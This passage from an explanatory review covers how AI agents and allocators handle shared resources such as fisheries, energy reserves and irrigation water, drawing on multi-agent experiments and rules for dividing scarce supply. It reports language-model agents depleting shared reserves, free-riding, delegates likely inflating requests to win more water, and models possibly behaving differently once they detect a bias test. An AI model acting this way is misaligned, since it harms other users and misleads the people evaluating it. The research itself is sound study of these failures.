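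An allocator could reasonably discount future benefits for uncertainty, using a probability that the group can inspect and dispute. It should not decide on its own to discount them further just because they come later. A delegate has more freedom because it can apply its user's impatience to her own gains. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog argues that everyone has to decide for themselves what moral responsibility towards shared resources means. If so, the people who share the resource should choose the discount rate, and the AI should tell them what it implies.

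### Groups that voted on what to leave

Later users cannot vote or retaliate, so their share depends on what earlier users choose to leave. Hauser, Rand and colleagues turned this into a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group, but they earned nothing for their restraint. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another, which served as the discount factor.

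When each player decided alone, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer. But the first group preserved the pool in only 4 of the 18 games that continued, and no pool was left by the fourth group. A few greedy players were enough to cause this. Four people who take 10 units each and one who takes 20 use up 60. If 68 per cent of people take 10 or fewer and groups form at random, all five members of a group will do so only about 15 per cent of the time.

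In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everybody received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. A selfish player could still propose 20, but three moderate players could now outvote two greedy ones. The share of players proposing 10 or less also rose to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. Most of the benefit disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players. In simulations that reshuffled the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three players.

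The players knew exactly where the threshold was, which a fishery manager seldom does. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) tested the effect of uncertainty by setting the threshold at 40 units and telling some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. Groups that voted refilled the pool 84.6 per cent of the time under this uncertainty and 87.5 per cent of the time when they knew the number. Groups that didn't vote refilled it 23.1 and 16.7 per cent of the time, respectively. In reshuffled simulations, uncertainty lowered the success rate with voting from 90.3 to 78.3 per cent, which suggests that it does some harm even when groups vote.

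There may be other ways to bring later users into the decision. According to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Kamijo and colleagues asked one member of each three-person group to represent future people, and these groups left more for their successors. An AI could perhaps take that role, though the experiment did not test one.

These results are encouraging, but Balmford and colleagues' players could earn a bonus of at most one dollar. A pool that either refills completely or collapses at once is also simpler than the lake with *r* = 0.4, where overfishing can look harmless for a decade. The partial-voting result matters most for an allocator. If users vote on a limit but two large farms can ignore it, the vote probably won't save the reservoir.

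### Four agents and a shared energy reserve

An AI can also neglect the future even if no one has chosen a discount factor for it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four language-model agents in charge of four electricity users who shared a reserve. All four agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

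Each user had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and needed 10 kWh at night, of which the agent could switch off up to 3 kWh. With nothing switched off, each user still needed 2.75 kWh after using the surplus, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started at 30 kWh and regrew by the logistic rule. If the agents together requested more than it held, each received the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covered the rest. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduced the reserve's future capacity.

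Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going "for as long as the run lasts". The prompt included a warning that heavy draws would lower future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate, trade or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, so that the group's 11 kWh of demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the reserve's maximum sustainable yield. The last two are the scarcity conditions. They ran each model ten times in each condition and measured the reserve gap. To calculate it, they took how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest at the end of each night, as a proportion of that level, and averaged this over the run. Nights at or above that level counted as zero.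 They also repeated the harshest condition with the models set to reason for longer.

| Model | Demand 0.8 × yield | Demand 1.0 × yield | Demand 1.1 × yield | Demand 1.2 × yield | 1.2 × yield, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

When the reserve could meet demand, the agents left it in good condition. When demand was 10% above the yield, every model ran the reserve down, and the average reserve fell below the level at which it grows fastest between rounds 8 and 12. With demand 20% above the yield, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 ordinary runs, on average by round 14 with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT.

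In the harshest condition, the same agents had to buy at least 93 per cent of their grid power in the second half of the run. An empty reserve does not regrow under the logistic rule, and no group put back enough energy to restore it.

The shortage was small. In the harshest condition, the reserve could replace 9.17 kWh a round against a demand of 11 kWh. If each agent had cut roughly 0.5 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, they would have made up most or all of the shortfall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this by computing what a single planner would do for all four users. At a discount factor of 0.95, the planner kept the reserve gap at zero in every condition, so the depletion was avoidable.

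They also calculated what would happen if each user cared only about its own supply. These selfish users also sustained the reserve at 0.95 but ran it down at 0.90, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarcity conditions, almost exactly the same as Grok's. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, and that self-interest alone does not explain the result.

The evidence that restraint was feasible is stronger than the evidence about impatience. In the selfish calculation, each user commits permanently to one pattern of use, but the five fishers on the lake decided again every month and had a reason to overfish even if they cared about the future. The match with 0.90 also does not hold in a further test with faster regrowth and higher demand, where selfish users at 0.90 would have produced a gap of 0.193 but the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717.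 The researchers say that poor planning, a weak grasp of regrowth or failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but did not help the other two models, so the cause may differ between models.

The set-up also made it harder for the agents to look ahead. Each agent saw the reserve's current level and expected inflow but not its earlier levels, so it could not see the reserve falling over time. Showing the agents those earlier levels, or a forecast, would be worthwhile before concluding that they give no weight to round 20. Newer models may also do better.

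The experiment banned communication, so an even larger open question is whether the same agents would fail if they could talk, although most groups in GovSim, an earlier simulation that allowed discussion, still depleted their resource. The agents here could not propose that everyone cut half a kilowatt-hour or check whether the others had done so, and they lacked nearly everything that helped Ostrom's irrigators. The experiment shows what can happen when people delegate use of a shared battery to capable agents that have no way to reach an agreement.

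### Taking too little

An AI that always held back would avoid emptying the reserve, but it would waste some of what people could safely use. Fishers who keep the lake with *r* = 0.4 at 80 tons catch 6.4 tons a year when they could have 10. They can catch more later because the extra fish are still there, but an idle hour on a computing cluster can't be recovered.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies this kind of loss. Sixteen agents each had to finish one job before a deadline, using either of two simulated servers. Server A broke down, then recovered and could take six jobs a round. Server B could take two a round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after the recovery.

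Agents often did not check whether a resource had recovered. In one test with two models, agents whose earlier requests had all gone to option B made 1,152 decisions without once trying option A. A 69-word explanation that A might recover changed this, but only when the status report was detailed enough. With the explanation, 99 per cent of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A when the report was detailed, but only 1 per cent did when it was brief.

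Learning that A worked did not solve the problem either. In a later test, nine agents with one round left saw a record of a successful job at A. Together the servers could finish eight jobs. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so the group finished about six jobs and left B idle. With the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents favoured B and the group finished 4.9. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74 per cent chance of picking A, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

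Making the agents differ helped. When each received its own random number, with no instruction about what to do with it, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini's groups finished 7.25 instead of about 5. Sol's groups did worse than before when every agent in a group received the same number. Claude Haiku's agents all chose A whatever they saw. The cause resembles one Mori and Johnson suggested for overloaded systems, where agents that reason alike from the same information make the same move. Ezaki and colleagues propose a coordinating AI that assigns the jobs one at a time, but they have not tested it.

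An AI agent allocating water from a reservoir could make the mistake of keeping a drought limit in force after the rain has returned. It should take fresh readings on a fixed schedule and raise the limit in steps as the stock recovers. It makes sense to cut quickly and raise slowly, because overharvesting can permanently damage a stock that regrows, while underharvesting usually doesn't. Raising the limit slowly can still harm users, since a crop that dies under an outdated limit won't come back when the limit is lifted.

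## Whether groups of language-model agents restrain themselves

Unlike the agents that drained the shared energy reserve, the agents in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) could talk to one another. The paper introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which many later experiments reuse or adapt.

### How GovSim works

GovSim's fishery is the lake with five fishers again, with a language-model agent in each fisher's place. Every month has four steps:

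1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. All five catch their fish at the same time, and everyone learns what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 months. The survival rate is the share of runs that last that long.

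Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic in different settings. In the pasture, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river. All five agents in a run use the same model. Their instructions explain the rules without encouraging either cooperation or greed.

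Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7 per cent, GPT-4-turbo 40 per cent and Qwen-110B 20 per cent. Most smaller models never lasted the full 12 months, and many used up the resource in the first month. Since the first harvest comes before the first discussion, those groups used it up before any agent could propose a limit.

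The 2024 scores are now history, because developers have long since replaced these models. The tests of why the groups failed are still useful.

### Why the early groups failed

Talking helped. Piatti and colleagues took the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent and ran them again without the discussion step, and overuse rose by 22 per cent. When the agents could talk, they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable threshold. About 54 per cent of their remarks were negotiation and 45 per cent shared information or proposed solutions. Only 1 per cent were excuses or punishment. (GPT-4-turbo sorted the remarks, and a human checker agreed with 72 per cent of a sample of its labels, so these proportions are rough.)

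When the models were asked how much to harvest without a group to consult, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave each model 150 problems that required it to calculate the sustainable threshold, assuming all five agents would take equal amounts. Scores on this test accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Scores on a version in which the models had to judge for themselves what the others would take accounted for 82 per cent.

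That pattern fits the researchers' explanation that most models could not work out the long-term effect of everyone's greed. It does not prove that explanation, because a larger model tends to be better at most things, including arithmetic and negotiation. A better test keeps the model the same and changes one other thing.

Piatti and colleagues told each agent, through a note in its memory, that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The note was based on universalization, the practice of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it, which philosophers associate with Kant. With the note, groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

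### Moral reasoning or arithmetic

The note draws on a moral idea, but it also contains the answer to the calculation that the models kept getting wrong. The evidence suggests that this answer accounts for most of the note's effect.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the fishery runs. Without the note, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. With it, each caught 120 tons over the year, which is the 10 tons a month that a full lake can supply to each agent. Groups running on GPT-4o lasted all 12 months without the note, but they were overcautious, and each agent caught only 71 tons. With the note, each caught 116. This increase suggests that the note works by telling agents the safe limit, since an appeal to conscience probably wouldn't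 lead restrained agents to take more fish.

Universalization does not require moral vocabulary. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a simple learning program that does not process language. It looks for the catch that would serve an agent best if every agent took the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking 10 tons a month forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons today, compared with 20 tons for emptying the lake at once. The program settles on 10 tons each and keeps the lake full for all 12 months.

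But the arithmetic can't fully explain the agents' restraint, because the note gives them no selfish reason to obey it. An agent that learns the limit is 10 tons can still gain by taking 11, as the human fishers could. GPT-4o-mini's agents kept to 10 anyway. Perhaps they were already inclined to cooperate and only needed to know the limit. Or the number may have worked as an anchor, like the 11 tokens already filled in for the human players in Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiment. Testing a note with a wrong number would help distinguish these explanations.

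A prompt with no number in it can also make the resource last much longer. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without discussion, using agents based on Qwen3.5-35B. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 months. Another prompt had each agent first determine whether the agents' claims overlapped and whether what one agent took was lost to the others, and then work out how to divide the work. This raised the figure to 85.2 per cent. Without the part about overlapping claims, it dropped to 58.1 per cent, because the agents divided up the whole pool instead of only the amount it could replace.

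Yuan and colleagues also asked each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that. This barely helped, at 32.2 per cent. Like the five human fishers, an agent that expects the others to take as much as they can has a reason to do the same.

The practical advice for someone building a delegate or an allocator is much the same whichever explanation is right. A separate program can calculate the current threshold and give it to the agents every round, much as Mímir's numerical program checks each proposed amount of irrigation. This is easier than relying on the model to do the calculation, but it works only as well as the estimate of the stock.

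### Results with newer models

In Curvo and colleagues' reproduction, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full 12 months in all three of their fishery runs. This looks like a large improvement over the 2024 results, but the fishery was the easiest of the three original scenarios, and the reproduction did not include the other two.

Borah (2026) ran a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, with four agents and a pool of $120 that also doubled. With equal powers, groups running on GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B survived in every run, and o4-mini's groups survived in 40 per cent. But an agent in this game gives up only a quarter of a point for each $3 it leaves in the pool. It would earn 1 point by taking the $3, and it immediately earns 0.75 points by leaving it, because every agent gets a quarter of what remains. When one agent moved last and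 could take everything that was left, GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100.

Rehm (2026) ran a more recent and harder test in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. The paper mainly studies agents that write their own laws, but its comparison groups could only fish and talk, as in GovSim. Each agent also needed 7 tons a round, which could include savings, and dropped out permanently if it fell short. Five agents needed 35 tons from a lake that could supply 50. Rehm ran each model five times.

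| Model | Runs in which the lake lasted 12 rounds | Runs in which nobody dropped out either | Average rounds completed | Harvest as a share of the sustainable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 11.0 | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 10.0 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 12.0 | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 12.0 | 87.7% |
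| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 86.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 8.4 | 55.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 58.8% |

The lake lasted in 29 of the 40 runs. With five runs per model, the difference between three successes and five could easily be luck, but Claude Haiku 4.5's result is hard to attribute to chance because its groups took more than the sustainable threshold in every round they completed. Newer models are evidently not always more restrained, and models trained to reason at length can be less so. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models free-ride in public goods games.

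The lake's survival is a poor measure by itself, as Mistral Large 3's results show. Its groups never exceeded the threshold, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still fishing at the end. The others had caught too little to continue, even though the lake had fish to spare. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups avoided this by taking exactly 35 tons a round, the bare minimum, but left another 15 tons unused.

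Rehm also had to choose a new measure of overuse, and counted the rounds in which the group's total catch was too high. GovSim's published formula counts an individual catch as overuse only if it exceeds the threshold for the whole group, so five agents could empty a full lake by taking 20 tons each without the formula counting any overuse.

Success depended heavily on having fish to spare. In another set of runs, the lake's capacity shrank over several rounds to 65 tons, which cut the sustainable harvest to 32.5 tons. The lake could still supply what five agents needed over all 12 rounds, but no more. The fish stock lasted in only 20 per cent of these runs, and GPT-5.4 Mini went from five successes to none. The same model depleted the energy reserve in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study when supply was short. Rehm's agents could talk to each other, so conversation alone does not seem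 to prevent depletion.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models now in use. The newest models tested are mostly small, cheap versions, though a company might choose to run cheap models at every gate of a canal.

### When one agent in the group is weaker

Real delegates will come from different companies, so Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the lake's fish stock in all three runs. The weaker GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but complied after the others proposed 10 tons each. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted the year in only one run in three, and with three it lasted a single month.

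Stronger agents could not always keep a mixed group from failing. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini failed in every run, after 3.7 months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never had trouble. One possible explanation is that the group agreed on a limit that was sustainable only when the lake held 100 tons. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth takes 20. Forty tons remain, and the lake recovers to only 80. If all five then take 10 tons each month, the stock falls to 60 in the third month and 20 in the fourth, when they exhaust it. To prevent this decline, each agent would have to cut its catch to 8 tons after the first month.

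A newcomer told to be greedy also lowered GPT-4o's survival rate in the original study, but GPT-4o-mini was not told to be greedy. An incompetent agent can ruin a shared resource as thoroughly as a selfish one. The damage happens before the first conversation, so it would make sense to set a harvest limit before anyone starts and restate it whenever the stock changes.

### What happens in larger groups

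Agents can hold a conversation in a group of five, but not in a group large enough to represent a city. To make larger groups practical, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model to write each strategy first in words and then as computer code. The code then played the game, so the researchers did not have to consult the model every round. They collected 512 strategies from each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for each of two attitudes, collective and selfish.

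In the common-pool game, each agent chooses every round whether to take its equal share of the whole stock or only half that share. A full stock recovers completely if every agent takes half a share, but nothing is left if they all take a full one. The agents can't communicate, and they see only how many others took half a share in the last round.

When every strategy came from instructions to look after the group, Claude's and GPT's groups did well at all sizes up to 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 their total harvest was only halfway between the worst possible and the best. So telling agents to look after the group doesn't guarantee that they will write a strategy that can do so.

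Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up choosing collective instructions, and welfare was 91 per cent. In groups of 64, only 19 per cent did, and welfare was 15 per cent.

The researchers' explanation is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, who then do visibly better than everyone else. If half of all users choose restraint, a randomly formed group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely restrained. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero, so restrained agents end up in groups with selfish ones, and users see the selfish agents do better. The farmers who switch away from a restrained delegate would be responding to the same pressure.

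The result is more a warning about unregulated delegates than a forecast. Real users don't choose software on payoff alone, and these agents had no way to negotiate and no limit on what they could take. Metering their use and setting quotas would make it a very different game. Still, the result weakens the case for expecting restraint among four or five agents to persist among dozens.

### Whether success in GovSim means anything outside it

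A model might do well in GovSim because its training data included the game or similar ones. The code and prompts are public, and overfished lakes are a standard example in economics teaching. Models from 2024 are very unlikely to have been trained on GovSim itself, but newer ones may have been. Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted only 2.6 rounds, which suggests that recall alone isn't enough, though Rehm's minimum catch made the game less familiar.

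Sensitivity to wording is the more serious worry, because researchers have measured it. Yuan and colleagues ran the same arithmetic with three different stories. With the ordinary prompt, the resource lasted 46.5 per cent of the 12 months when the story was about fish, 21.3 per cent when it was about pasture and 11.7 per cent when it was about pollution. Piatti and colleagues had noticed a similar gap and suggested that fishing is easier because it involves one quantity, while the other stories make the model relate sheep to grass or widgets to water.

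Curvo and colleagues changed the scenario more drastically. Their agents shared a house in which trash built up, and each had to spend time removing it or the house would become unliveable. The mathematics was the same as in the fishery, but nearly every model succeeded. Llama-3-8B lasted two months with fish and 12 with trash, and GPT-4o-mini went from one month to 12. Some groups discussed taking turns, which none had done in the fishery. They suggest that the models treat a threatened loss differently from a possible gain, as people often do. A simpler explanation may be that some models habitually name large numbers, which empties a lake but also cleans a house. Translating the fishery scenario into Japanese, by contrast, made little difference to how long the fishery lasted.

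These results make it hard to call any model simply cooperative. For example, an irrigation district would learn little about how its allocation agent would manage water by testing it on a fishing scenario.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that when a game states its rewards openly, a model may reproduce a strategy from its training data instead of working one out. To make this less likely, their simulation doesn't tell agents how effort turns into fish or later income. Agents choose how hard to fish, see how they and some of the others fared, and can pay to punish another agent. They also propose and vote on a shared norm. Each agent must eat a fixed amount, and a run ends when the fish stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

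When the fish regrew quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds. The DeepSeek-R1 agents kept adjusting how much they fished, whereas the others adopted a cautious norm early and kept to it. When regrowth was slow, groups of smaller models collapsed early whether their initial instructions were altruistic or selfish.

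The researchers then removed parts of the simulation. Groups that neither voted on a norm nor learned from one another's results lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 in the full simulation. Groups that learned from one another but didn't vote lasted only slightly longer, at 17.6 rounds. Groups that began selfish did surprisingly well when they voted without learning from one another, lasting 38.2 rounds. An agent that copies whoever has just caught the most will often copy an overfisher, and the same problem arose among Willis and colleagues' users.

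These experiments show that some models can manage a resource without being given a formula. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the models recognized a familiar scenario, because the agents still knew they were fishing in a lake, and some began with the instruction to preserve it for future generations. A model trained on many accounts of overfishing could guess that it was expected to show restraint, even without a payoff table.

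GovSim's agents also know the exact size of the stock, and they don't act on behalf of users. An agent that draws canal water for a farmer has a user who wants a good crop and may tell it to open the gate. GovSim is a fairly easy test of restraint because an agent can agree to take 10 tons without refusing a user who wants 20.

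## Rules for dividing what can be taken

GovSim's five fishers could settle on 10 tons each because nothing distinguished them. They had all fished the lake equally long, and none had a larger family to feed. Real users differ in these ways, so a group that agrees on a total still has to decide how much each user gets.

### The total and the shares

An allocator can easily confuse deciding how much can be taken with deciding how to divide it. Suppose a reservoir can supply 50 units of water this month, and its five users ask for 5, 10, 10, 15 and 30, a total of 70. An allocator that grants each request because it seems reasonable on its own will overdraw the reservoir by 20 units. The limit of 50 has to be based on the state of the reservoir, regardless of what the users ask for.

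A fair division does not necessarily protect the resource. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated a hundred years of farming and fishing by nine households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. In one version, a national authority predicted each year's flow from a 20-year average and gave every household the same number of irrigated fields. The authority misjudged the flow, and farming collapsed despite the equal shares.

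### Fifty units and five requests

Say the request for 5 units comes from a household, the two requests for 10 from small farms, and the requests for 15 and 30 from a medium and a large farm. The medium and large farms have been there longest. Five rules divide the 50 units as follows.

| Rule | Household (asks 5) | Small farm (asks 10) | Small farm (asks 10) | Medium farm (asks 15) | Large farm (asks 30) |
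|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, capped at the request | 5 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Proportional cuts | 3.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| Equal losses | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 26 |
| 5 units each, then proportional | 5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 18.9 |
| Oldest users first | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 15 | 30 |

An even split would be 10 units each. The household wants only 5, and the small farms want no more than 10, so 25 units remain for the two larger farms, or 12.5 each. Proportional cuts give everyone the same fraction of their request, 50/70 or about 71 per cent. Under equal losses, everyone gets 4 units less than they requested. The fourth rule follows a compromise in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026). It first gives each user a fixed amount, here 5 units, then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each request. Under the last rule, the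 two oldest farms get all they requested, which leaves 5 units for the other three users. The table assumes those three split it equally.

### Inflated requests

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes proportional division as the most widely used of these rules. However, it rewards exaggeration. The medium farm wants 15 units and gets 10.7. If it asks for 23.6 instead, it gets the full 15, and everybody else gets less. If the other four users all double their requests while the household honestly asks for 5, the household's share falls from 3.6 units to 1.9. If the household then doubles its request too, the shares return to where they started, but the allocator can no longer tell from the requests what anyone needs. A delegate told to get its farm as much water as possible will probably discover the benefit of exaggerating faster than the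 farmer would.

Capped equal shares are harder to exploit. The medium farm gets 12.5 units whether it asks for 15 or 50, and a small farm already gets the 10 it wants. As *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) notes, the economist Yves Sprumont showed in 1991 that nobody can gain by lying under this rule. His result assumes that each user has an ideal amount and prefers not to exceed it. A small farm that could sell its surplus would gain by asking for 30, because it would then receive 11.7. The rule therefore works better for water that a farmer has to use this week than for a quota she can sell.

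An allocator might ask for evidence and fine anyone who exaggerates, but collecting evidence costs honest users something too. Zumer and colleagues worked out when such costs keep everyone honest. Proving a true unit must never cost more than that unit brings in, and claiming a false one must never cost less than it brings in. They found that neither proportional division nor capped equal shares can guarantee honesty once proving a true claim costs anything at all. Under capped equal shares, for example, the large farm gains nothing by documenting its thirtieth unit, since it will receive 12.5 regardless. (That particular failure is fairly harmless, because leaving those units unclaimed doesn't change anyone's share.)

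The rule that keeps people truthful over the widest range of costs belongs to a family of rules derived from the Talmud. With these five requests, it produces the same shares as equal losses, so the household receives 1 of the 5 units it asked for. A rule that is excellent at getting people to tell the truth can therefore still divide water badly.

With capped equal shares, however, a user can get more by registering as several users. If the large farm registers as three farms asking for 10 units each, it collects 22.5 units instead of 12.5, and the small farms drop to 7.5 each. Proportional division prevents this, since three requests for 10 receive as much as one for 30. Software can easily open extra accounts, so an allocator that uses equal shares has to know who its users really are. Where it can, it should also base shares on facts it can check, such as household size or field area,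 instead of on requests.

### Grounds for a larger share

The case for equal shares is that no user has to justify her claim and anyone can check the result. But equal shares don't account for differences in size between users, so if each household counts as one user, a family of eight gets no more than a person living alone.

Need is the obvious reason to divide a resource unequally. A unit of water that keeps someone alive matters more than a unit that improves a harvest, and the Peruvian irrigators who switch to a subsistence minimum in a drought seem to agree. But someone has to judge who needs what, and a language model may judge people's characters along with their needs.

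In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. People in trouble for reasons outside their control received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their trouble. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem, such as drinking, who had taken no steps to deal with it. Most models split the money equally nearly every time when the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, but average gaps of $121 by race and $102 by gender appeared when the requests also described different situations. Lukk notes that the models may have split the money equally because they detected a test of bias. An irrigation district could avoid many of these differences by defining need as a set number of litres per person.

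Rewarding farmers for what they contribute gives them a reason to maintain the canal, and the communities in Cox and colleagues' review that rewarded contribution nearly always succeeded. But a farmer who is too ill to dig still needs water, and a rich farmer can contribute more and so become richer.

Prior use protects people who have come to depend on a supply. Under Colorado's constitution of 1876, whoever first put a stream's water to beneficial use has the better right to it. In a dry year, the holder of the oldest right receives the full amount before the next in line receives any, as in the last row of the table. A farmer with an old right can plant an orchard, and a bank can lend her money for it, because both know her place in line during a drought.

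But the system rewards people for arriving first, which is a weak reason to give them priority. In Colorado, the people it treated as first had often arrived after others whose use the law did not count. The system can also discourage saving water, because a right-holder who leaves water unused for ten years may lose the right to it.

### Adding benefits or multiplying them

An allocator could instead consider how much each user would benefit from the water and choose the division with the best overall result, which requires a way to combine the benefits. Suppose two farms share 10 units of water, and each unit earns the first farm $300 or the second $100. If the allocator adds the benefits, the best division gives everything to the first farm, for a total of $3,000. If it multiplies them, the best division gives each farm 5 units, because the product is largest when the farms split the water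 evenly and zero if either gets nothing.

Maximizing the sum sends water to where it produces most, which is a serious advantage when water is scarce. But it also leaves the second farm with no water whenever the first can earn slightly more per unit. Maximizing the product prevents that, but the resulting equal split earns only $2,000.

Engineers who design controllers for canals, power grids and traffic often face this choice, and they usually add up users' costs or benefits. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice should depend on which comparisons between users the designer can defend. They start from a few basic conditions, for example that the controller should prefer an outcome if every user does. They then apply results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group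 decisions.

- If the designer can compare how much an extra unit helps different users, the controller should add up their benefits.
- If the designer can tell only who is worse off than whom, it should do the best it can for the worst-off user.
- If the designer can measure each user's gains but can't compare them with anyone else's, it should multiply the gains.
- If the designer can compare both gains and overall levels of well-being, it can combine the average with extra weight on inequality.

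Multiplying works without comparisons because the scale of measurement doesn't affect which division is best. If the second farm reported its earnings in cents instead of dollars, every product would be a hundred times larger, so 5 units each would still be best. The same change would reverse the answer under addition.

Shilov and colleagues put irrigation in the third group. What a given amount of water is worth depends on the soil, the crop and the rain, and a regulator can rarely measure it well enough to compare two farms. They also allow farms to hold different water rights. If farm *i* has rights *cᵢ*, receives *xᵢ* and earns *qᵢ* per unit, the controller maximises the product of the terms

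(*qᵢxᵢ*)^*cᵢ*

The division that maximizes the product makes *cᵢ*/*xᵢ* the same for every farm, because otherwise moving a little water from one farm to another would increase the product. Each farm therefore receives water in proportion to its rights. The earnings *qᵢ* don't affect this division, so the regulator doesn't need to know them and the farmers have no reason to lie about them.

The same approach can produce capped equal shares. If the five users in the table have equal rights, and each one's benefit rises steadily up to her request and then stops rising, the product is largest when they receive 5, 10, 10, 12.5 and 12.5. If their rights are instead proportional to their requests, the approach produces proportional cuts. It can calculate shares from rights, but the users still have to decide who has which rights.

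They also have to choose a starting point for measuring gains. In their irrigation example, Shilov and colleagues measure gains from having no water at all, but in a traffic example they measure from the delays drivers already face. On a canal, starting from present use would guarantee that nobody got less than they do today, which would in effect be a prior-use rule.

### The upstream farmer

Suppose the large farm sits at the top of the canal. It doesn't need to exaggerate its request, because it can open its gate and take 30 units before the water reaches anyone else. Capped equal shares would require it to let 37.5 of the 50 units pass, but that rule won't work unless somebody controls or at least meters the gate.

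In Shi, Frantz and colleagues' simulation, all but three upstream households were in debt by about the tenth year when each household along the river maximised its own income. The researchers then included in each farmer's payoff a charge that rose with the number of fields the farmer and a neighbour irrigated. After a hundred years, household budgets ranged from 4,042 to 4,620, compared with −246 to 3,310 without the charge. The poorest household with the charge was better off than the richest without it, so even the upstream farmers gained, partly because enough water now reached the lake to keep its fish alive.

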